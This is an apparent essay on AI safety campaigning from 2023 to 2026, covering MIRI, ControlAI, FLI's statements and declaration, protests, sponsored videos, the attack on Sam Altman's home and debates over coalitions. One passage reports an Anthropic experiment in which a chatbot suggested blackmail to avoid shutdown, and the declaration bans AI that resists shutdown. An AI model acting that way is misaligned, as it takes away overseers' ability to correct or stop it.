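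MIRI thought that never building superintelligence would be tragic, but that humanity should wait until it knew how to build it safely. MIRI left protests to others because protests did not suit its strengths. Its communications team had only two members at the start of 2024, according to its review of that year. One commenter on Bourgon's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

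The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and do not choose their goals directly. They think a superintelligence made this way would probably pursue goals incompatible with human survival and be able to achieve them. Soares toured with the book, and Transformer reported that he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. In September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), though the meeting alone does not show that MIRI prompted it.

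### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI took the same message to legislators one at a time. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies aimed at superintelligence and the abilities that could lead to it. ControlAI's own list includes bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research and hacking, as well as licences for developers of advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running a system, that it would not use a forbidden ability. The second step is to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position on these policies. ControlAI wanted countries to pass national laws before agreeing on a treaty. It published the plan so that anyone could carry it out in their own country.

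ControlAI began in Britain in December 2024. Its staff emailed lawmakers they had never met, briefed those who agreed to a meeting, and openly described the risk of extinction. They then asked each lawmaker to sign a statement, speak publicly about the subject and finally act in parliament. More than 20 had signed within three months. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did this work. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at "more than 125", so growth had probably slowed.

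Signing committed these lawmakers to fairly little. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises the benefits of specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then says Britain can gain the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping the government's promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Signatories did not call for a ban on superintelligence, the first item on ControlAI's own list, or promise to vote for any bill.

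ControlAI asked for more in Canada, where lawmakers signed a statement calling on their government to negotiate an international system to prohibit superintelligence, as AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records. ControlAI's undated page *Superintelligent AI* puts the number of signatories at more than 30 and claims briefings of more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. The Canadian signatures are fewer but better evidence of support for a ban.

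### Whether ignorance was the obstacle

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, defended it in February 2026 in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He argued that most politicians did not know about the danger and that very few resisted the argument once they heard it. He divided campaigning into attention, information, persuasion and action, and wrote that ControlAI skips persuasion because people already care about staying alive. Policy specialists had told him that extinction and binding rules lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment. He replied that 112 British lawmakers had by then signed ControlAI's statement.

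About half of the briefed lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed afterward. This is good evidence against the specialists' warning, since many politicians heard a blunt account of extinction and then signed a related statement. It is weaker evidence for Alfour's larger claim, because lawmakers who agree to meet an unknown group about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI might not persuade half of the rest.

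A critic replying to Alfour counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, out of 650, among the 112. A parliamentary motion critical of AI had recently attracted 33. The critic also searched for public remarks by five of the 35 and found remarks about superintelligence from only one, Ben Lake. For the others he found either nothing or comments on topics like deepfakes and the environmental effects of data centres. Another commenter distinguished easy political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from hard ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. The commenter argued that information might be enough to get politicians to do the easy things, but that the hard ones would require persuasion.

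Alfour answered that he had set out to show that people were wrong to think the subject couldn't be mentioned. He also wants to lead lawmakers through a series of public acts, each harder than the last. Some lawmakers have gone further than signing. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

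lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest and cheapest. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45, and the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year. But all 87 were members of the House of Commons, while fewer than half of ControlAI's supporters were. The co-authors also belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclosed. Their most useful figure may be one about email. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages to politicians, which the co-authors credit with only five to ten signatures. Meetings were far more effective.

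### Why other groups said less

Some organisations avoided talk of extinction to protect their credibility with officials, as Duleba's advisers had recommended to her. Others did so because it was easier to raise money for work on present harms. Alfour admitted that ControlAI itself had started with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, partly to get funding.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, wanted a gentler approach to suit the audience. His main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to run "full speed ahead" towards people who are worried about their children or about data centres. Transformer's own example is an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind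 the local school.

Alfour regards most of this as avoidance. He calls it "the Spectre", a habit in the safety community of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. His examples include technical safety jobs at AI companies, groups that test AI systems, and think tanks that rarely mention extinction to policymakers. He blames the habit partly on friendships between safety advocates and company staff, and argues that advisers who believe in the danger are dishonest if they hide it from politicians.

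The critic who counted the signatures thought ControlAI's results were too modest to justify this accusation. He thought it unclear whether campaigning for a ban achieves more than smaller steps, such as better tests and more money for Britain's AI Security Institute. He also pointed out that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, one of the testing groups that Alfour had dismissed.

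### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI returned to an explicitly existential demand on 22 October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A short preamble lists the fears behind the demand, from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction.

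The first condition concerns safety and the second concerns consent, so the public could still refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. This made the statement acceptable both to people who hoped for superintelligence eventually and to people who never wanted it. The 2023 pause letter had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement sets no time limit or capability threshold, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

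More than 50,000 people signed within weeks. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and listed among them five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited living scientists, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Bloomberg Government reported that the signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Cheat Sheet*, a briefing page for volunteer lobbyists, later put the total at more than 136,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, had not signed this one at its launch.

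The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work, and that working this out would be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of agreement gives people a reason to do that work. ControlAI had already published detailed proposals, but the statement's signatories, including Bannon and Prince Harry, had not signed those. The statement is therefore evidence of wide support for stopping superintelligence, but not for licences, controls on chips or any other means of doing it.

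Tegmark also divided the AI safety community into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think someone will build it anyway, and people who do not want to race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, called this division counterproductive.

### Protests

PauseAI and similar groups held street protests to press the demand, at first with very few people. Two campaigners attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said turnout was low because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" (Transformer, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

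In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike, directing their demands at AI companies rather than governments. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's office for a week, had found a brief PauseAI protest frustrating. He thought protesters could pressure a company only by coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

Trazzi then organised a protest called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026, where Soares and Elmore spoke outside Anthropic's office. The protesters wanted company heads to promise to pause if all the others did. FLI had hoped for a similar joint promise in 2023.

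| Date | Event | Reported attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 | Foot |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds | Mills |

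Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that the September protest took place outside Dreamforce, a large software conference. That same week, PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street. Foot wrote that tens of thousands of people had joined its campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. PauseAI called its November rally its largest so far, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

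This growth fits a theory that the research group Social Change Lab set out in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in 2025. The group found no mass movement on AI at the time and argued that one would need shared grievances, leaders with a compelling story, resources, political opportunities and a trigger event, which usually enlarges a movement that already exists. PauseAI UK had been repeating its message for three years, with wording that changed much less than the news, when the stories of September 2026 brought it new supporters. However, signing up online takes almost no effort, and far fewer people came to a rally than signed up.

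Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug, a British campaign against the power of technology companies, organised the December march. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, puts present harms first, including misinformation, surveillance, copied creative work and environmental damage. It also says that AI hurts women, trans people and racial minorities more than others. The turnout of hundreds is therefore not evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

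### Paid work with video creators

Campaigners also began paying people who already had large audiences. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another channel to collaborate on received 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti counted 14 such collaborations up to January 2026, with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total.

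FLI started a programme to fund videos in 2025, with plans to spend $100,000 a month, and had supported 30 projects by the following April. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley for about a dozen creators, required them to devote 60% of their output during the course to AI's effects on society. Both job losses and catastrophe counted, so creators could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. Some of the videos these groups paid for explained how researchers measure AI progress or described odd behaviour by existing systems.

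View counts do not show whether viewers believed a video. Hank Green, who hosted a programme that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the arguments seriously.

The search for large audiences also encourages exaggeration. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety, including one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He said few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views, but anyone who saw only the title would have had a poor idea of the experiment.

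### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, over shots fired at Altman's house. Police later released them while the investigation continued.

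The suspect's known link to the movement is what he wrote and read. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a fictional war against thinking machines. He had also written online about the risk of extinction, and an account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The posts suggest that he took the danger seriously and knew the movement's arguments, but they do not show that PauseAI or MIRI directed him or knew of any plan.

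PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". In late 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a senior member of another group, Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence then too, and PauseAI already barred its members from illegal activity. CAIS had earlier parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips circulated of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories.

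Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on inflammatory talk by "doomers". Political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump had already applied the word to the whole safety community, which they accused of holding back American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After the attack, the industry's supporters could also present these opponents as dangerous.

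Lehane's charge has some force, because a person who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified, and campaigners who spread that belief cannot choose who hears it. Transformer answered that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. It also argued that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Many of those who celebrated the attack online seemed angry at billionaires and showed little interest in superintelligence. One attack is too little evidence to establish how often warnings of extinction lead to violence.

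The attack also raised the question of whether a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates, known as the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab had said in 2025 that confrontational activists can help moderates by drawing attention to their cause. She cited Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but put home insulation on the political agenda. She thought violence was more likely to damage a whole movement. PauseAI nevertheless drew its largest crowd seven months after the attack, so any damage did not stop it from growing.

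## Deepfakes, children, jobs and the broad coalition

FLI called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, but between 2023 and 2026 it also joined unions, women's groups, churches and parents in campaigns about harms people could already see. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes for about six months before it turned to extinction risk. These alliances started a dispute that still divides the AI safety community, where some expect people who care about jobs, children or data centres to become allies against the larger danger and others fear they will take over the campaign.

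### One letter for both kinds of harm

On 25 October 2023, a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Encode (then Encode Justice) wrote to eight members of Congress. AI ethics researchers had spent months accusing FLI of distracting people from present harms. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), the two groups' letter, urged lawmakers to "reject the false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. It first listed biased algorithms, disinformation, the erosion of democracy and lost jobs. It then cited reports that GPT-4 could give bomb-making instructions and that AI meant for drug discovery could design chemical weapons, and ended with AI that people might be unable to control, with "potentially existential consequences".

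The groups proposed to address all of this with a single system of federal licences, similar to a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe, and that its benefits outweighed its risks, before releasing it. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control. A new agency, modelled on the US road-safety regulator, would run the scheme.

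Licensing was a reasonable answer to the charge of distraction, because one inspection could find both kinds of fault. But it would not have ended the competition for attention, since the most capable models would get the strictest scrutiny and a biased hiring tool can be simple software. The proposal also covered high-risk uses of simpler systems, so the balance would have depended on how the agency spent its time.

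### Encode's move towards catastrophic risk

Encode first worked on facial recognition and biased algorithms, and took up catastrophic risk later. In the joint letter, it described itself as a movement of nearly 900 young people who would inherit the AI that others were building. It said this was why it took "the specter of catastrophic AI" seriously, and promised not to abandon its "unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms". According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, discussed the shared interests of AI ethics and AI safety on FLI's podcast the following February.

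Encode's best-known later bills, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, dealt with the companies that build the most advanced AI. The group had reordered its concerns more than it had replaced them, since children's safety still came second on its list in 2026. Encode had begun as a youth group focused on facial recognition, but it was now leading with catastrophic risk and had partly swapped priorities with FLI. FLI was buying television advertisements about work and children, although it had begun with extreme risks.

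### The campaign to ban deepfakes

ControlAI began campaigning against deepfakes in Britain in December 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* dates the launch of the joint Campaign to Ban Deepfakes to February 2024. Encode and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley supported the campaign, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the children's charity Plan International and the Artists Rights Alliance. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes the coalition as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

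The organisers' reasons all concerned current harm. FLI wrote that sexual deepfakes had increased by more than 400% between 2022 and 2023 and deepfake fraud by 3,000%, and that elections were at risk. The campaign wanted governments to criminalise creating or spreading deepfakes and to let victims sue. It also wanted companies held liable all along the supply chain, including those that develop AI models, host them or provide the computing power, as ControlAI set out. The organisers thought punishing users alone would fail because a few companies supply the technology and billions of people can use it.

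Developers would have to show that they had taken steps to prevent deepfakes. FLI had recommended legal liability for AI harms alongside its pause letter in 2023, and a rule that holds developers responsible for deepfakes could later be extended to much worse harms. FLI did not give this as a reason for the campaign, though it may have been part of the appeal. Hamza Chaudhry, one of its policy specialists, did connect deepfakes to catastrophic risk in an April 2024 article for The Hill, *Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe*.

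The partners agreed more about the harm than about the remedy. In May 2024, NOW's members went to Congress to support two bills. Nunes (2024), NOW's president, wrote that one would "crack down on creators of deepfake images" and that the other would help prevent and prosecute cybercrimes. Neither bill, as she described it, put the burden on the companies that develop the models. That same month, FLI recommended amendments that would extend the deepfake bills before Congress to developers, which it considered the "core cause of the problem".

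A related open letter attracted signatories who disagreed about extinction risk. *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (Tong, 2024) reports that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, put the letter together and that Bengio signed it. CAIS helped to prepare or promote it, according to PR Newswire, and FLI and ControlAI promoted it by email. FLI listed Stuart Russell and Steven Pinker among the signatories, four years after the two had debated existential risk on its podcast. The name of Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini was removed from the list after publication.

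By June 2024, ControlAI had persuaded 64 British legislators to endorse a ban on deepfakes, a rate of about 110 a year, compared with about 94 a year for its later statement on superintelligence. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns asked for different things and may have had different numbers of staff. Still, talking about extinction does not seem to have lost ControlAI much support in Parliament. Counting how many of the 64 went on to sign the later statement would be a better test of deepfakes as an entry point, but ControlAI's account of the campaign does not include that number.

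### Advertisements for families and workers

Protect What's Human, FLI's 2026 campaign, put the near-term framing on television. FLI spent $1.2 million in North Carolina alone on television, streaming and online advertisements, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news site. FLI aimed to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI. In "Hands", an advertisement about the people who built America, FLI asked for "commonsense safety standards", a phrase that commits supporters to very little.

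The Future of Life Institute is more direct on its website. On *Protect what's human*, a page that asks readers to take action, it warns of "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans" and shows a graph of accelerating AI progress. People who see the slogan only on television do not encounter this worry about control.

The campaign also led to work with little connection to superintelligence. In March 2026, FLI announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work could help families regardless of what happens with more powerful AI.

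### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders in a New Orleans hotel. Tegmark had sent the invitations. Nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to a Verge report that the Institute for Family Studies, a participant, republished as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. She told The Verge (2026) that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by telling participants that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*.

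FLI published the result, 33 principles under five headings, on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) says the coalition wrote them over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The third principle repeats FLI's 2025 demand for a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Another would forbid AI systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

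*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the main demand of the existential campaigns but omits their main reason for it. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. Its preamble warns instead of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. Signatories could support the ban because they feared for human survival or for wages, or because of their religious beliefs, without having to discuss those differences with each other.

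| | Research letter, 2015 | Pause letter, 2023 | Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Asks whether to build minds that might replace us | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Children | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No exploitation through emotional attachment; tests of chatbots before release |
| Work | Only in the attached research document | Asks whether to automate all jobs | Shared prosperity; public consent to major changes in work |
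| Corporate power | Not mentioned | Company leaders should not decide alone | No AI monopolies or bailouts; criminal penalties for some executives |
| Main request | Research | A pause of at least six months | 33 principles for policy |
| Typical signatories | AI researchers and company founders | AI researchers and technologists | Unions, religious groups, political figures and AI researchers |

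Two of the declaration's five headings concern corporate power, which takes up more of the text than superintelligence does. Surprisingly, none of the 33 principles deals only with employment. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wrote a supplement to address this. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles, insisted that work must be central to any debate on AI, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. It then listed eight policies of its own, including collective bargaining and copyright protection. None concerned superintelligence, so the institute's support is weak evidence that American unions want to ban it.

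The same caution applies to other signatories, because in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as FLI first published it, only FLI signs the preamble, and the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They included Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, as well as Bengio and Russell. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft and had attended the Puerto Rico conference as a founder of DeepMind, also signed. The declaration includes criminal penalties for executives, which few other heads of AI development would endorse.

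Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* contrasted this breadth with the 2023 letter, whose most famous signatory, Elon Musk, went on to found an AI company. The Future of Life Institute says it later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a one-day assembly based on the declaration. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

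Partners could also change the message. Ekō, a group that runs online campaigns against corporate abuses, collects signatures for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with a petition that begins with billionaires like Musk and Sam Altman "racing to see who can conquer AI first". Ekō blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills and for making the rich "even more filthy rich". It criticises Musk even though FLI organised the declaration and Musk had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023. The petition doesn't mention superintelligence, but on one point it is blunter than the declaration, saying that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out".

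### Humans First

CAIS, which had published the one-sentence warning of extinction, helped create an organisation to bring left and right together on AI. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme *War Room*, recalled in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that CAIS's leaders began discussing the idea with him in summer 2025. He thought the warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated but strong enough to build a movement on. Two CAIS staff members incorporated the organisation in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money.

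Humans First launched in a New York church in March. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led its left-wing coalition. Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, led its right-wing coalition.

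The partnership lasted a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. "In theory, it was a great idea," she told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026), but she found that left and right worked too differently and even used different words. McCoy helped set up a separate group for the left before leaving. Allen also left, because he had wanted a nonpartisan organisation.

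In May, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's supporters asked him to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before companies released them. It then campaigned against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, with protests that summer and a bus tour in September called the "Data Center Revolt". According to Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, Kremer argued that technology companies were making local communities pay for their infrastructure. The tour's stops included Lincoln, Illinois, according to Raju (2026), in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*.

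Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training AI, so a person who fears extinction and a resident who fears a higher electricity bill can both oppose building more. They would disagree if the developer offered to pay the resident's bill, because that would address only the resident's concern.

### The case for a coalition

In Transformer's April 2026 article on why the safety movement needs ordinary people, McCoy argued that the safety community will always lose a contest of money and influence with the industry unless it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He said that those most affected by AI fight hardest, so a movement should begin with their jobs, their children or the data centre next door. He called these problems "symptoms" of one disease, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. In his view, people who warn of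 extinction are describing the same disease from another angle.

John Sherman of GuardRail Now wants campaigners to take "side roads" to the subject of extinction. He thinks ordinary people should explain the danger in their own communities because, to most of them, the safety community sounds like foreigners speaking another language. He also wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business", which requires customers and workers as well as voters.

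McCoy and Sherman claim that near-term harms attract more people. They separately claim that people who come for those harms will move on to the larger risk.

The evidence on protest turnout has become less one-sided since the article came out. McCoy said that talk of extinction would not get "hundreds of people to show up to a protest". That prediction proved wrong within eight months, when about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally in November 2026. A Humans First protest that Transformer attended in Kenilworth, New Jersey, drew just over 30, though in a rainstorm and heavy wildfire smoke. That one protest does not show how widespread opposition to data centres is, since local groups in many places opposed them before Humans First arrived.

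There is less evidence that people who worry about one danger go on to worry about the other. In Kenilworth, none of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest, said her focus was "on opposing the data center". Kremer fits the claim better. She told the Washington Examiner that she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and within months she was asking the president to approve advanced models before release. However, an organisation that CAIS had created recruited her for this purpose, so her route may be unusual.

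### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025. He objected to safety groups and their funders deliberately building a popular movement, which he thought would do more harm than good. He did not object to members of the public caring about AI.

Leicht first argues that people join a movement for a simple demand and may regard any change to it as betrayal, but experts still don't know which policies would make advanced AI safe. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, its demand would already be unworkable. Its leaders also couldn't point to results to justify a new demand, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and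 move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht's model of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one demand but, he argues, could not redirect them to another issue.

Organisers have since found ways around part of this problem. The superintelligence principle in the Pro-Human AI Declaration doesn't specify a model or an amount of computing power, so it can't go out of date in the way Leicht describes, but it also gives legislators no guidance on where to draw the line. Humans First changed its main demand from model approval to obstructing data centres within a few months, without an obvious revolt among its supporters. Leicht was probably too pessimistic about whether movements can change their demands. The change fits his next worry better, because the new demand was more popular and less closely related to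 the risk from advanced AI.

The worry is that other causes would capture the movement. Leicht wrote that arguments about loss of control are too complicated to hold a crowd's attention, so organisers would draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. These causes are easier to explain and campaign on, and would gradually take over until the movement became an "everything bagel" of populist commitments. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

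Humans First is the clearest case in his favour. CAIS incubated it to build support for AI safety, but within half a year it had become a partisan group best known for opposing data centres. Allies' other aims can also be awkward. Spitfire News, criticising Humans First from the left, pointed out that one of the group's organisers had praised an AI plan by Senator Marsha Blackburn. The outlet regards her bill on children's online safety as a threat to information for gay and transgender teenagers. During the launch period, McCoy was defending his "weird bedfellows".

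In the declaration, by contrast, the ban on superintelligence survived negotiation with unions, churches and political activists who had plenty of other priorities. FLI kept control of the text by writing the preamble and organising the drafting. Capture seems to depend on who controls the text and the organisation, and Humans First gave that control to a leader with her own following.

Leicht also feared that a movement built by safety groups would discredit support that already existed. In his account, senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition was genuine. If the movement's opponents could trace protests to a few funders, officials might dismiss all public concern as astroturf, manufactured support posing as a grassroots movement.

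Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described Humans First as a vehicle for effective altruists that used "populist aesthetics" to hide its origins. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused it of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up protests. Kremer denied taking money from the effective altruist donor critics named, but acknowledged that the group had not repaid CAIS. Transformer, whose main funder has also given to CAIS, reported that such criticism seems to have played a significant part in the April split.

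It is less clear that anyone in power stopped listening. Transformer found the criticism mostly on the social network X and in private conversations in Washington. The residents of Kenilworth were real and had their own reasons for fighting their data centre, although one political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First's photographs of protesters were AI-generated. In September, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) treated the bus tour as one more difficulty for Republican candidates in close races, who would not usually worry about protests they thought were fake. Leicht predicted the attack correctly, but so far it has done less damage than he expected.

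Leicht's last objection concerns the radical flank effect, in which militant groups help moderate ones. He accepted research showing that this can happen, provided the public can tell the groups apart. In AI safety the two share funders and often acquaintances, so he expected the worst behaviour of any protester to harm the experts who brief officials. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, opponents did use it against the movement, as he had warned, and industry figures blamed "doomers" in general. But the attack did not visibly deter new allies. More than 60 Trump supporters signed the Humans First letter the following month, and the declaration kept gaining signatures.

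### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht would rather have a mix of separate organisations, each speaking for people with a specific stake in AI, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse images. A narrow group has less room to drift from its purpose, and its mistakes do less harm to the safety community because the public doesn't associate the two.

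This position is closer to McCoy's than either man's rhetoric suggests, since both want allies who are not mainly worried about extinction. They differ over whether to merge those allies into one movement. Keeping groups separate has worked better so far. The declaration, which let groups keep their own names, members and disagreements, grew from about 100 individual signatories to more than 900 in nine months. Humans First brought left and right into one organisation and lost half of it in a month.

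But narrow groups also pursue narrow remedies. NOW had a strong claim to speak for the victims of deepfakes, but it supported bills aimed at the people who make deepfakes, while FLI wanted legislation to reach AI developers. Encode is also an imperfect model, because by 2026 it was no longer narrow. It had put AI-enabled catastrophe at the top of its list, which makes it look more like a safety organisation with young members.

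### The warning against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a different complaint. It criticizes safety advocates for "hobby politics", meaning public comments on subjects such as housing, the Middle East or campus culture. It argues that each opinion loses them some trust among people who disagree, and gains nothing for AI safety. The essay compares them to an astronomer who warns Congress about an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would reasonably make people wonder how real the asteroid was.

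Treaties, liability and controls on computing power are also political, but the essay accepts them because the cause requires them. It cites climate change as a warning, since that became a left-wing issue in America despite its universal message about saving the planet. The fossil-fuel industry worked hard to make it one, and activists helped by taking positions on many other issues. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan and cultivate champions in both parties, and that their public figures keep their views on other causes to themselves.

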